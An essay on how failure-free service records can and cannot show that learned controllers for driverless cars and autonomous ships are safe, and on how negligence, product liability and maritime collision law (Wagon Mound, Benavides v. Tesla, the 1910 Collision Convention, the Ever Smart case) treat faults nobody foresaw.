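In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty cases in which Waymo taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. The company changed its software, but the district reported further cases, and in December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles. Unlike one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule, which endangers children on a single route, a fault in shared software can cause the same offence wherever the company operates.

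A fleet's average failure rate doesn't show how many vehicles will fail at once. If each of 1,000 vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, about one fails each day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in nine million days. If they instead share a fault that appears only under conditions occurring one day in 1,000, each vehicle still fails once every 1,000 days on average, but all 1,000 fail on the same day. That would overwhelm tow trucks, remote operators and emergency services equipped to handle one stopped vehicle a day.

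One advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction can remove it from every vehicle. Uber could change its path prediction across the whole fleet, whereas no one can update all human drivers after one of them makes a mistake. This helps only if the correction works, which should be checked, given the cases in Austin after the first software change.

### How much service without a failure is enough?

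A developer may argue that a system has run for a long time without a serious failure. The rule of three shows how much this proves. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which n trials without a failure would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

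p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be about 0.1 percent.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, using only a record without deaths, a developer needs

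n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the developer would need to record nearly 100 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Less serious accidents happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. But a system may be better than humans at avoiding minor accidents and worse at avoiding some rare kind of fatal accident. The earlier collisions involving Uber's test cars were mostly minor ones in which the test car was hit, and that record could not be used to estimate the danger to someone crossing a dark road.

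Miles are a poor measure of a ship's exposure to collision risk, because a vessel can cover hundreds of nautical miles offshore without having to give way to anyone and then meet a dozen vessels in the last five miles before port. If Saronic's 4,500 miles had passed without a collision, the rule of three would put the upper limit at one collision per 1,500 miles, but that figure would be nearly meaningless for a harbour. Counting encounters in which the vessel had a duty to act would be more informative, as it was in Müller and colleagues' tests.

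#### Trials that are not independent

The formula assumes independent trials, but passages on the same day share weather and traffic. A standard correction replaces n with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of passages in each group, such as a day, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (all the same).

The public trial of milliAmpere 2 made 400 crossings in three weeks, or about 19 a day. If none ended in a collision and the crossings were independent, the upper limit on the collision rate would be 0.75 percent per crossing. With a correlation of 0.1 within each day, the 400 crossings would count as about 143 independent ones, and the limit would rise to 2.1 percent. The value of 0.1 is assumed, and nobody can measure the correlation from a record without failures, since every outcome is the same.

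Software updates are a further problem, because miles driven with an old version count towards the safety of a new one only if the update has not introduced new faults. Uber's extensive changes after Tempe probably made its cars safer, but a developer could not simply add the miles from before and after such changes and treat the total as the new system's record. Starting again from zero after each update would be too strict for a cosmetic change and perhaps too lenient for a retrained network, whose behaviour may have changed anywhere. Most updates fall between these two cases, and the formula does not specify how much of the old record to keep.

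For rare conditions, the relevant sample size can be tiny even for a huge fleet. During the San Francisco power cut, thousands of crossings of dark junctions tested whether a car could get across one, but there was only one test of whether the whole service could cope with a blackout of that size. Doubling the number of taxis would have provided more crossings without adding a second test of the service. Similarly, a shipping company with 200 identical controllers learns about an unusual fog, a failure of satellite positioning or a port strike mainly from how many times such an event occurs, and only slightly from how many ships are in it.

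## Foreseeability in negligence and product liability law

A long record of service seldom proves that a learned controller is safe, so some controllers will go to sea with faults that their developers have not found. When such a fault injures someone, the developer will often argue that nobody could have expected it. This defence can defeat a negligence claim, because the injured person has to show carelessness, and it is not careless to fail to guard against a danger that no reasonable person would have anticipated. The defence is much weaker in a product liability claim, where the court examines the product more than its maker's conduct. Shipowners' claims against each other after a collision follow separate rules, but a claim against the company that built the controller depends mostly on these two kinds of liability.

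### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the injury. Foreseeability (whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm) can matter to each of the three.

A judge decides whether there was a duty. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held that a car maker owed a duty to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer, because anyone could foresee that a badly made car would injure the people in it. By the same reasoning, a company that sells controllers for passenger ferries can hardly deny a duty to the passengers. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, which injured a woman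 some distance away. The same court found no duty to her, because nobody could have foreseen danger to someone standing there. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, reports that American states still disagree about whether duty should depend on foreseeability. Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it. Most states do, and most of their courts consider whether the particular injury or risk was foreseeable.

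Breach depends on what the defendant should have done. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been and what it would have cost to prevent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose that training a controller in narrow channels costs £300,000 and lowers each ship's lifetime risk of a collision there from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, and that an average collision costs £5 million. For a single ship, the training prevents £20,000 of expected loss, so leaving it out is not negligent by this test. For a fleet of 50 it prevents £1 million, and leaving it out is negligent. The figures are invented, and English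 courts weigh the same factors without a formula. But the cost of correcting shared software stays much the same as the fleet grows, while the expected loss keeps rising.

Breach does not require anyone to foresee the exact injury. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two equally drunk friends drive home separately. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The drivers are equally negligent because both exposed others to the same range of dangers.

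Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual part is whether the injury would have happened anyway. If it would have, the claim can fail even when the failure was easy to foresee. Meyer and colleagues' ship, for example, might have got lost at Froan even with practice in narrow channels, because it had no memory. A claimant whose only complaint was the missing training would have to show that it would have helped, and would probably need the developer's software to do so.

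The legal part of causation, which English lawyers call remoteness and American lawyers call proximate cause, limits how far liability extends. A careless defendant who caused the harm still isn't liable if a reasonable person would not have foreseen harm of that kind.

### What counts as the same kind of harm

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. The wharf's owners stopped the welding, made inquiries and then resumed it. Molten metal apparently set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil. The oil then caught fire and seriously damaged the wharf.

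In *The Wagon Mound*, the trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf's slipways, which it did. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, held in 1961 that foreseeable damage by fouling did not make the defendants liable for unforeseeable damage by fire. The wharf's owners would have won if the judges had described the harm simply as damage to the wharf.

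*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) had a different outcome. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a break. Two boys aged eight and ten went in. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The lower courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even if this way of getting burned was not.

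Together, the cases require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the way it comes about. It can be hard to decide what counts as the same kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cement cover slip into a vat of very hot liquid. The splash hurt nobody, but a minute or two later a chemical reaction in the cover made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger from the foreseeable splash, and the injured man lost. A judge who had described the harm as burns from hot liquid could have followed *Hughes* and decided for him.

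A later case held that the *Wagon Mound* fire was foreseeable. The owners of two ships at the wharf had also sued, and on their evidence the trial judge found that there had been a slight risk of fire. In 1966 the Privy Council held the defendants liable. A competent ship's engineer would have known of the risk, and there was no good reason to run it, since stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The wharf's owners had been in a poor position to argue that the fire was foreseeable. If the ship's engineer should have foreseen it, so should the people who were welding above the oil. Under local law at the time, any contributing fault on the part of the wharf's owners would have defeated their claim.

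### Three descriptions of a ship lost in a narrow channel

Suppose that a developer trains a controller with islands and with traffic, but never with traffic in a channel too narrow for a detour. In service, a ferry meets another vessel in such a channel, leaves its route to avoid it, can't find a way back, and runs into a moored boat. A passenger breaks an arm. The lawyers could truthfully describe the failure in any of these ways:

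| Description | Who could have expected it | What the developer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | Anyone | Keep the ferry in port, or buy insurance |
| A failure to handle traffic in confined water | A developer who tested the two together or read about similar trials | Train in narrow channels, keep the ferry out of them, or give control to a crew |
| This exact sequence of turns and speeds | Nobody, unless a search happened to find it | Correct the response to this sequence |

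If "a collision" is specific enough at every step, foreseeability excludes almost nothing, because every ship can collide with something, and the test no longer separates careful developers from careless ones. If the court instead requires the exact sequence of moves to be foreseeable, it excuses every developer, because no two accidents consist of the same moves, and developers would benefit from making their controllers more complicated. *Hughes* is a strong argument against this narrow description, since nobody could have predicted the boys' exact accident either.

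The middle description fits breach best because it shows which precautions were possible. A court can ask what it would have cost to add narrow channels to the simulator, and whether the operator's route included any. For remoteness, the broad description is often enough. A broken arm in a collision is the kind of harm that makes careless steering dangerous, even if the ship's track was strange. The passenger can therefore use different descriptions for breach and remoteness.

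A defence lawyer can still try to narrow the middle description, for example by adding that the other ship approached from an unusual angle. The passenger's lawyer can widen it to "familiar conditions in an unfamiliar combination", which has caused problems in experiments on ships and robot arms. No developer can test every combination, but a reasonable one should have tested traffic in a narrow channel if the ferry's timetable takes it through one every day.

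### Unforeseen and unforeseeable

A failure is unforeseen if nobody at the company thought of it, but it is unforeseeable only if a reasonable developer with the knowledge available at the time would not have thought of it either. A company that sold a boat like Batista and colleagues' without measuring the delay in its thrusters could truthfully say it had not foreseen the delay and still lose in court, because a workshop test would have revealed it.

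*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) involved an unforeseeable danger. Two patients became paralysed after operations in 1947. The hospital had stored ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the Court of Appeal accepted that some of the disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. It rejected the claims because anaesthetists in 1947 did not know that this could happen. A textbook warned of the danger in 1951, and a hospital that continued the practice after that would have been negligent.

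Published research on learned controllers can make their failures foreseeable. For example, a developer can now read about a trial in which ships failed when they encountered islands and traffic together. A developer whose own automated search has recorded a failure can't later call it unforeseen. If the developer never ran a search, the court has to decide whether a reasonable one would have. A search that takes days of computing is a real expense for a small firm, but it costs little compared with a collision between ferries.

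Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects liability to also deter AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Judging developers by what they should have known reduces this problem, since ignorance is then no defence. But some of it remains, because an injured person can much more easily use a company's own failure report in court than prove what an investigation would have found.

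### Does learning break the link between fault and harm?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that it is fair to hold makers responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control its behaviour. A learning machine's behaviour also depends on its experience, so its maker cannot fully predict or control it. It would then be unjust to blame the maker and pointless to blame the machine, so there would be nobody to hold responsible.

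The lawyer Curtis Karnow had reached a similar view in 1996 by considering causation. Karnow argued that when programs from many suppliers interact over a network, a court cannot sensibly pick out one cause or decide what anyone should have foreseen. Karnow proposed a registry that would certify such programs, charge according to risk, and pay for damage without proof of fault. More recently, according to Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee argued that if the people who built a system cannot foresee its results, it is hard to see how a "reasonable person" could.

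Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. The ship controllers in the experiments finish learning before they are tested, so a developer can run the final policy through as many simulated encounters as its resources allow. Matthias also assumes that people must be able to predict the particular act to be responsible for it, but negligence law does not require this. Someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable for a crash even if they could not predict where it would happen.

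Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI does not need an entirely new system of liability. According to Abungu, Herbosch thinks negligence still works as long as a reasonable developer or user could foresee the category of harm. Gabriel Weil takes a similar view of proximate cause and would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Both positions counter the defense that nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of moves. Neither settles how broadly to define the category of harm or the general risk, and the lawyers in the ferry case would disagree about this.

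Herbosch also sees a good case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. In American law, a product has such a defect when it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. For a design defect, the injured person often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Herbosch's classification would therefore make foreseeability much less important. The classification is somewhat awkward, because the usual manufacturing defect is one bad bottle among thousands, while a gap in training data affects every copy of the controller. It also requires a standard for "inadequate", since no dataset contains everything. One possible standard is how well the data cover the waters for which the company sells the controller.

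Several companies may each contribute to a failure. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, address this with a systems theory of foreseeability, reasonable care and causal responsibility along the chain of suppliers and users. The collision on Lake Erie shows why a wider view helps, because someone who examined only the software would have missed that nobody was keeping a proper lookout. However, each organization in a chain can blame the next one.

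Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for general-purpose AI models, but would make some cases easier to bring. If a model's behaviour clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the injured person could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Applied to ships, this would help the ferry passenger, who cannot find out which training decision was at fault. However, damages come only after an injury, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan considers liability inadequate on its own and calls urgently for regulation in advance, with government bodies or independent experts checking how developers investigate risks.

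### Did developers choose the unpredictability?

Abungu argues that the opacity and unpredictability of AI result from "abstraction choices", whereas scholars often treat these properties as facts to which the law must adapt. Developers often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making a system easy to interpret and predict, and they choose to let it act without supervision. A company that made these choices should not escape liability on the ground that its system was unpredictable.

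Abungu proposes a three-part reform. Courts should keep the existing rules wherever foreseeability already favours injured people. When deciding whether there is a duty, they should treat injuries from autonomous agents' malfunction, misalignment or misuse as foreseeable in general, without examining the particular injury. They should still examine the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, so that defendants are not liable for outlandish harms. Abungu writes about personal injury in American law and about agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no oversight. Most of the examples are office software, but the reasoning would also apply to an agent steering a ship.

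Meyer and colleagues made such a choice when they used an artificial sea to reduce computation. This was sensible in a research project, but a company that sold the resulting controller for use in an archipelago would have saved money but made its behaviour there less predictable.

Learning theory only partly supports Abungu's premise. Training data will lack some rare encounters, whatever kind of policy the developer fits to it. The developer could check what a completely readable policy would do in such an encounter, but would first have to think of the encounter. Simplicity does not guarantee safety either. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem applies to simple policies, and the Trondheim ferry's hand-written planner failed thousands of stress tests. If a readable controller is also less accurate, requiring one could cause more collisions.

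However, an unavoidable error can still be foreseeable. The same mathematics shows that some failures will remain, which makes it easier to prove that the general category of failure was foreseeable. It also makes breach harder to prove, because a developer is not careless for leaving in an error that no available method could remove. Developers can choose where the ship may sail, whether it has a monitor, and how quickly a human can take over. These choices largely determine whether an error injures anyone, so Abungu's argument is more convincing when applied to them than to opacity. Holding developers liable simply for using a learned controller would be strict liability, and Abungu's proposal does not go that far because it still requires breach.

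The reform may also change little for ships. After *MacPherson*, the maker of a ferry's controller would probably owe the passengers a duty anyway. The dispute would then be about breach and causation, and Abungu would keep the detailed inquiries into both. The reform would matter most in states where a judge might reject a claim at the duty step because the accident was unusual, before a jury could hear it.

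### The UK legal statement of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its main conclusion on autonomy, which is that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harms that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much will depend on what the system can and cannot do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

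The phrase "acts of the kind" suggests that the exact sequence of moves need not be foreseeable. But it refers to the system's acts, while *The Wagon Mound* was about the kind of damage. The difference could help a developer, because a collision is always foreseeable damage, but a ferry leaving its route and wandering among islands might not be a foreseeable kind of act. A court would have to decide whether the taskforce intended this difference.

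The taskforce is more cautious about duty for companies further up the supply chain. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its output was likely to contain harmful errors that users would struggle to detect. A ship controller is a narrow application, and an operator watching three ships at once may well miss its errors. A company may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has already sent out updates to address risks of harm. Taken alone, this would give companies a reason not to send corrections, but a company that knowingly left a dangerous fault in place would have trouble claiming it had taken reasonable care.

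The statement does not bind courts, but judges may find it persuasive because there have been few cases on AI harms. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* also notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

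Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, so foreseeability still matters, but it concerns what users do more than what the software does. Courts must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is close to Abungu's conclusion, and nobody has to prove that the manufacturer could have avoided the unpredictability.

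A controller that stops learning before it is sold still has to meet the general standard of safety, but it is not obvious what a ferry passenger is entitled to expect. Suppose a controller has fewer collisions than human crews overall but fails in a strait that any competent officer could handle. The manufacturer will cite the lower overall collision rate, and the passenger will reply that people expect a ferry to get through such a strait safely.

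The directive also makes the passenger's case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. A manufacturer that controls the software after the sale can also be liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

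Manufacturers are not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when they released the product or while they still controlled it. The standard for this defence is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the particular company knew, so it is stricter than reasonable care. If a week of automated searching would have revealed the failure, the defect was probably discoverable, even if a small firm could reasonably have decided not to pay for the search. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence in certain cases.

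*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judgment on the similar defence in the older law, suggests how the argument could go. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify it. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown defects, so it does not apply to a known defect, even one that nobody can find in a particular bag. A passenger could argue that everyone knows learned controllers contain undiscovered failures, so the defence is never available. The manufacturer could answer that the doctors knew of a specific infection, whereas the knowledge that a controller will fail somewhere is too vague to count as knowledge of a defect. The outcome again depends on how generally the court describes the problem.

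People, but not companies, can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury and some damage to property, excluding property used only for professional purposes. An injured passenger or sailor could therefore rely on it, but the owner of a damaged container ship could not.

### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns whether a manufacturer is liable when people foreseeably use a system outside the conditions it was designed for. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 with the driver-assistance system Autopilot switched on. He was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet,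 which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

The owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver. But the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane county road McGee was using. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they had designed them for. According to the plaintiffs, General Motors already did this. Autopilot had also locked McGee out 23 times in three months for inattention, and he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

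Tesla blamed the driver, who admitted he should have been watching the road. Tesla also argued that industry guidance left drivers to decide when to use the system, and that a manufacturer need not make a product foolproof. The judge allowed the design-defect claim to go to a jury because an injury can have more than one legal cause under Florida law, and there was enough evidence that the design encouraged drivers to rely on Autopilot where Tesla knew it was unlikely to work.

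In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because if McGee had sued over his own injuries, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

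The foreseeable danger was that inattentive drivers would rely on the system on unsuitable roads. Nobody had to foresee details such as the dropped phone or the parked Chevrolet. "A failure to handle traffic in confined water" describes a danger at about the same level of generality. The equivalent for a ship would be a controller whose manual restricts it to open water but whose software lets the crew switch it on in a strait. After this verdict, a developer would be unwise to rely on the manual alone.

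The case provides less guidance on failures inside a learned controller. The car had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian but gave no audible warning and did not brake. The main claims concerned where drivers could use Autopilot and how well it checked their attention, and did not depend on explaining why the car failed to respond. McGee's own carelessness also contributed to the accident. An uncrewed ship would have no driver to share the blame, though it might have a remote operator.

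The trial judge refused to overturn the $243 million verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed (Insurance Journal, 2026). Business groups supporting Tesla object to what they call a duty to adopt non-standard features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). If the appeals court agrees, car makers could more easily defend a design by showing that competitors lacked the missing safeguard. Developers of learned ship controllers have hardly any industry standard to point to. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again argued that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

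## Collision liability at sea and what the rules require designers to anticipate

After two ships collide, most of the money at stake usually passes between their owners. In most shipping nations, a 1910 treaty governs these claims. It bases liability on which ship was at fault, and it was written when a person steered every ship.

### Fault between two ships

The International Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law with respect to Collisions between Vessels, or the 1910 Collision Convention, assigns liability according to fault. If one ship was at fault, its owner pays for the damage to the other. If both were at fault, each owner pays in proportion to their ship's share of the fault, or half if the court can't establish the shares. If neither ship was at fault, or nobody can establish the cause, each side bears its own loss. An owner is liable even for the fault of a pilot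 whom local law required the ship to take.

Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, traces the role of fault back to Roman law. Under the Rôles d'Oléron, a sea code of about 1150, a ship that ran into an anchored vessel was liable for only half the total damage if her master and crew swore that the collision was not deliberate. Today the owner of the anchored vessel must prove fault to recover anything, but if he does, he recovers everything.

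The Convention also abolished legal presumptions of fault, so the claimant has to prove it. The United States never joined. Its courts still follow *The Pennsylvania* (1874), under which a ship that broke a rule meant to prevent collisions must show that the breach could not have caused the accident. If a learned controller broke the COLREGs, the shipowner would have to disprove causation in an American court. In an English court, the breach would be strong evidence of fault, but the claimant would still bear the burden of proof.

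### *Evergreen Marine v Nautical Challenge*

Proving a breach can be difficult even when both ships have full crews and good records. On 11 February 2015 the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates through a dredged channel, while the inbound tanker *Alexandra 1* waited outside for a pilot. They collided just outside the channel. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) puts the damage at over $9.3 million for *Alexandra 1* and over $2.5 million for *Ever Smart*.

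*Alexandra 1* had *Ever Smart* on her starboard side, so she had to give way if the crossing rule (Rule 15) applied. The trial judge, Nigel Teare, held that it did not. In his view, *Ever Smart* had to obey the narrow channel rule, which keeps ships to the starboard side of a channel, and *Alexandra 1* only had to show good seamanship. He put 80 percent of the liability on *Ever Smart*. The Court of Appeal agreed with him about the rules.

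The UK Supreme Court disagreed in February 2021, six years after the collision. It held that the crossing rule applied and that *Alexandra 1* should have given way. MLAANZ's *Jebel Ali Collision Prompts Focus on Crossing Rules* (2021) explains that, under the judgment, courts should set the crossing rule aside only where absolutely necessary, and the narrow channel rule does not determine an arriving ship's course until she is shaping to enter. The Supreme Court also held that the crossing rule applies if the two ships are approaching each other on a steady bearing, even if the give-way ship is not on a steady course.

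The case then went back to Teare, who divided the liability again in 2022 and still assigned most of it, 70 percent, to *Ever Smart*. According to EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, *Alexandra 1*'s failure to give way would have been harmless without the "gross" fault of *Ever Smart*, which had no lookout despite a warning from the pilot and also broke the narrow channel rule.

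Based on the published damage figures, and ignoring interest and costs, the first division of liability required *Ever Smart*'s side to pay a net $6.94 million (80 percent of $9.3 million, minus 20 percent of $2.5 million). The second required it to pay $5.76 million. The dispute about which rule applied was worth about $1.2 million, but the missing lookout mattered more to the final result.

### What a controller should learn from the case

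Suppose a developer trained a controller in 2019 for tankers waiting outside a channel. The Court of Appeal's decision was then the law in England, so a careful developer would have taught the controller that the crossing rule did not apply there. Two years later a new judgment made that training wrong, although nothing had changed at sea. In Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy, only the reward had shifted. A learned policy has to be retrained and retested after such a judgment, whereas a crew can read a circular about it.

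The Supreme Court's reading also requires information that many controllers lack. Some collision-avoidance programs classify an encounter by comparing the two ships' headings. If a ship's heading swings while it waits for a pilot, such a program could switch between "crossing" and "no encounter" from one minute to the next, while an officer taking compass bearings might see little change.

Whether an arriving ship is shaping to enter depends on what her crew is doing as well as where she is. Meyer and colleagues' controller receives no information about channels or other crews' plans, so it would respond identically to a waiting ship and an entering ship at the same position and speed. Norton Rose Fulbright asks whether AI will make this decision better than the people on watch. A controller with the right inputs might well, since fatigue and lapses of attention don't affect it, but it would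 learn whichever reading of the rule its developer had chosen.

Rule 2 makes the choice harder because the developer must also decide when a controller may depart from the other rules. Suppose that one encounter in 2,000 calls for a departure, and that the controller recognizes it but also departs needlessly in 1 percent of the others. It would then make about 20 unjustified departures for every justified one, and each would surprise a crew that expected it to follow the rules. With a stricter threshold, it would make fewer of these mistakes but miss more real emergencies.

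After a collision, a court would compare the controller's action with the ordinary practice of seamen. An officer can explain why he turned early, and the judge can decide whether to believe him. A neural network's record contains its inputs and commands, but usually no reason that a judge could assess. Experts could rerun the controller with small changes to the encounter, such as removing one vessel, to find out what the turn depended on. If the owner had kept the exact version of the software, these reruns would in some respects be better evidence than an officer's memory.

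### When no officer made the decision

On a conventional ship, the fault nearly always lies with someone on board, and the owner is liable as that person's employer. When a ship has no crew, a claimant has to look for fault in the controller's design or maintenance, the supervision from shore, or the decision to sail. The Lake Erie collision was largely a failure of supervision, because the remote pilot had the craft's navigational cameras off. An owner who sent a ship through an archipelago with a controller trained in open water could be at fault for the decision to sail.

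Design faults are different because the developer is usually a separate company from the shipowner. Under English law, employers are liable for the negligence of their employees, but generally not for that of independent contractors. It is unsettled whether a developer's carelessness counts as a fault of the ship under the 1910 Convention.

Suppose an owner buys an approved controller, installs every update, stays within the permitted waters and has a qualified operator on watch, but the controller still steers into a yacht because of a gap in its training. If an officer had made that mistake, the shipowner would have paid. Instead, the yacht's owner may have to sue the developer for negligence, outside the Convention, and bears the loss if the developer was careful too. Replacing the crew could therefore leave collision victims worse off even if it made collisions rarer.

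Claimants may want to sue the controller's developer because shipowners can cap what they pay. The 1976 limitation convention, under limits in force since 2015, caps property claims for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tons at 1.51 million special drawing rights (roughly $2 million), regardless of the other vessel's value. A developer usually has no such cap unless a court accepts that the shipowner is responsible for the developer's actions.

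National Law Review reports that the IMO's Legal Committee found that the liability treaties can largely accommodate autonomous ships. But the committee thinks that "fault", "negligence" and "intention" need reconsidering for harm that autonomous technology causes.

### Treating the software as a member of the crew

One proposal is to keep the Convention and treat the controller's mistakes as if an officer had made them. The court would compare the ship's movements with those of a competently handled ship, and the owner would pay if they fell short. The rule on compulsory pilots supports this, since it already makes owners liable for navigators they did not choose or train. Under the proposal, whether the developer could have foreseen the mistake would not matter to the claim between the ships, just as courts do not ask whether a shipping company could have predicted exactly how its second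 officer would misjudge a crossing.

A lawyer can object that software cannot be negligent, because it owes no duties, and that an employer's liability requires a wrong by an employee. Legislation could deal with that, but choosing a standard of comparison is harder. If the court compares the controller with a competent human officer, it excuses the controller for missing something only a machine could have detected in time. It also faults the controller for a mistake no officer would make, even if the controller has fewer collisions overall. If the court compares it with a competent machine instead, someone has to establish what competent machines do, and hardly any are in service.

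The human standard seems better for now, because the crew of the other ship has to predict what the controller will do, and under the COLREGs they can base that prediction only on how a competent officer would act.

### Strict liability for owners

Under strict liability, the owner of an autonomous ship would pay for the damage it causes without anyone having to prove fault. Strict liability already applies to some pollution from ships and to injuries to passengers. Carey suggests that it may also be the logical solution, though one with some difficulty, for collisions of ships navigated without human control, and sets out five reasons given by Barış Soyer.

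Complex software makes it slow and expensive to divide fault among several companies. The software's decisions may reflect its designer's ethical choices, which a court would find hard to call faults. A program that keeps learning may behave in ways its designer didn't intend. The public may accept an unfamiliar risk more readily if compensation is certain. And courts' decisions in this area reflect views about policy anyway.

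The argument about continued learning is weak when a controller stops learning before it is sold. The argument about cost is stronger, but strict liability may only postpone the expense, because an owner who has paid damages will often sue the developer to recover the money, and a court must then examine the software.

Collisions also differ from oil spills because both sides are usually ships. The figures from Jebel Ali illustrate the difficulty, if we imagine that both ships had been autonomous:

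| Rule | *Ever Smart*'s side pays ($m) | *Alexandra 1*'s side pays ($m) | Net to *Alexandra 1* ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, divided 80:20 | 7.44 | 0.50 | 6.94 |
| Fault, divided 70:30 | 6.51 | 0.75 | 5.76 |
| Equal shares | 4.65 | 1.25 | 3.40 |
| No fault proved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each strictly liable for the other's damage | 9.30 | 2.50 | 6.80 |

Strict liability happens to give a result close to the fault-based ones here, because the ship that was more at fault also suffered less damage. If the ships had behaved the same way but the damage amounts had been swapped, *Ever Smart*'s side would have received a net $6.8 million under strict liability, but only about $1 million under the 70:30 division.

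Under strict liability, the owner of an autonomous ship would have to pay even when a crewed ship had turned the wrong way in front of it. Legislators could reduce the payment according to the crew's fault, but courts would then still have to compare the conduct of the two ships. Strict liability works better for claims by people who had no part in the navigation, such as swimmers or the owner of a jetty. Extending it to claims between ships would also require changing a treaty or persuading many states to leave it.

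### Product liability for makers

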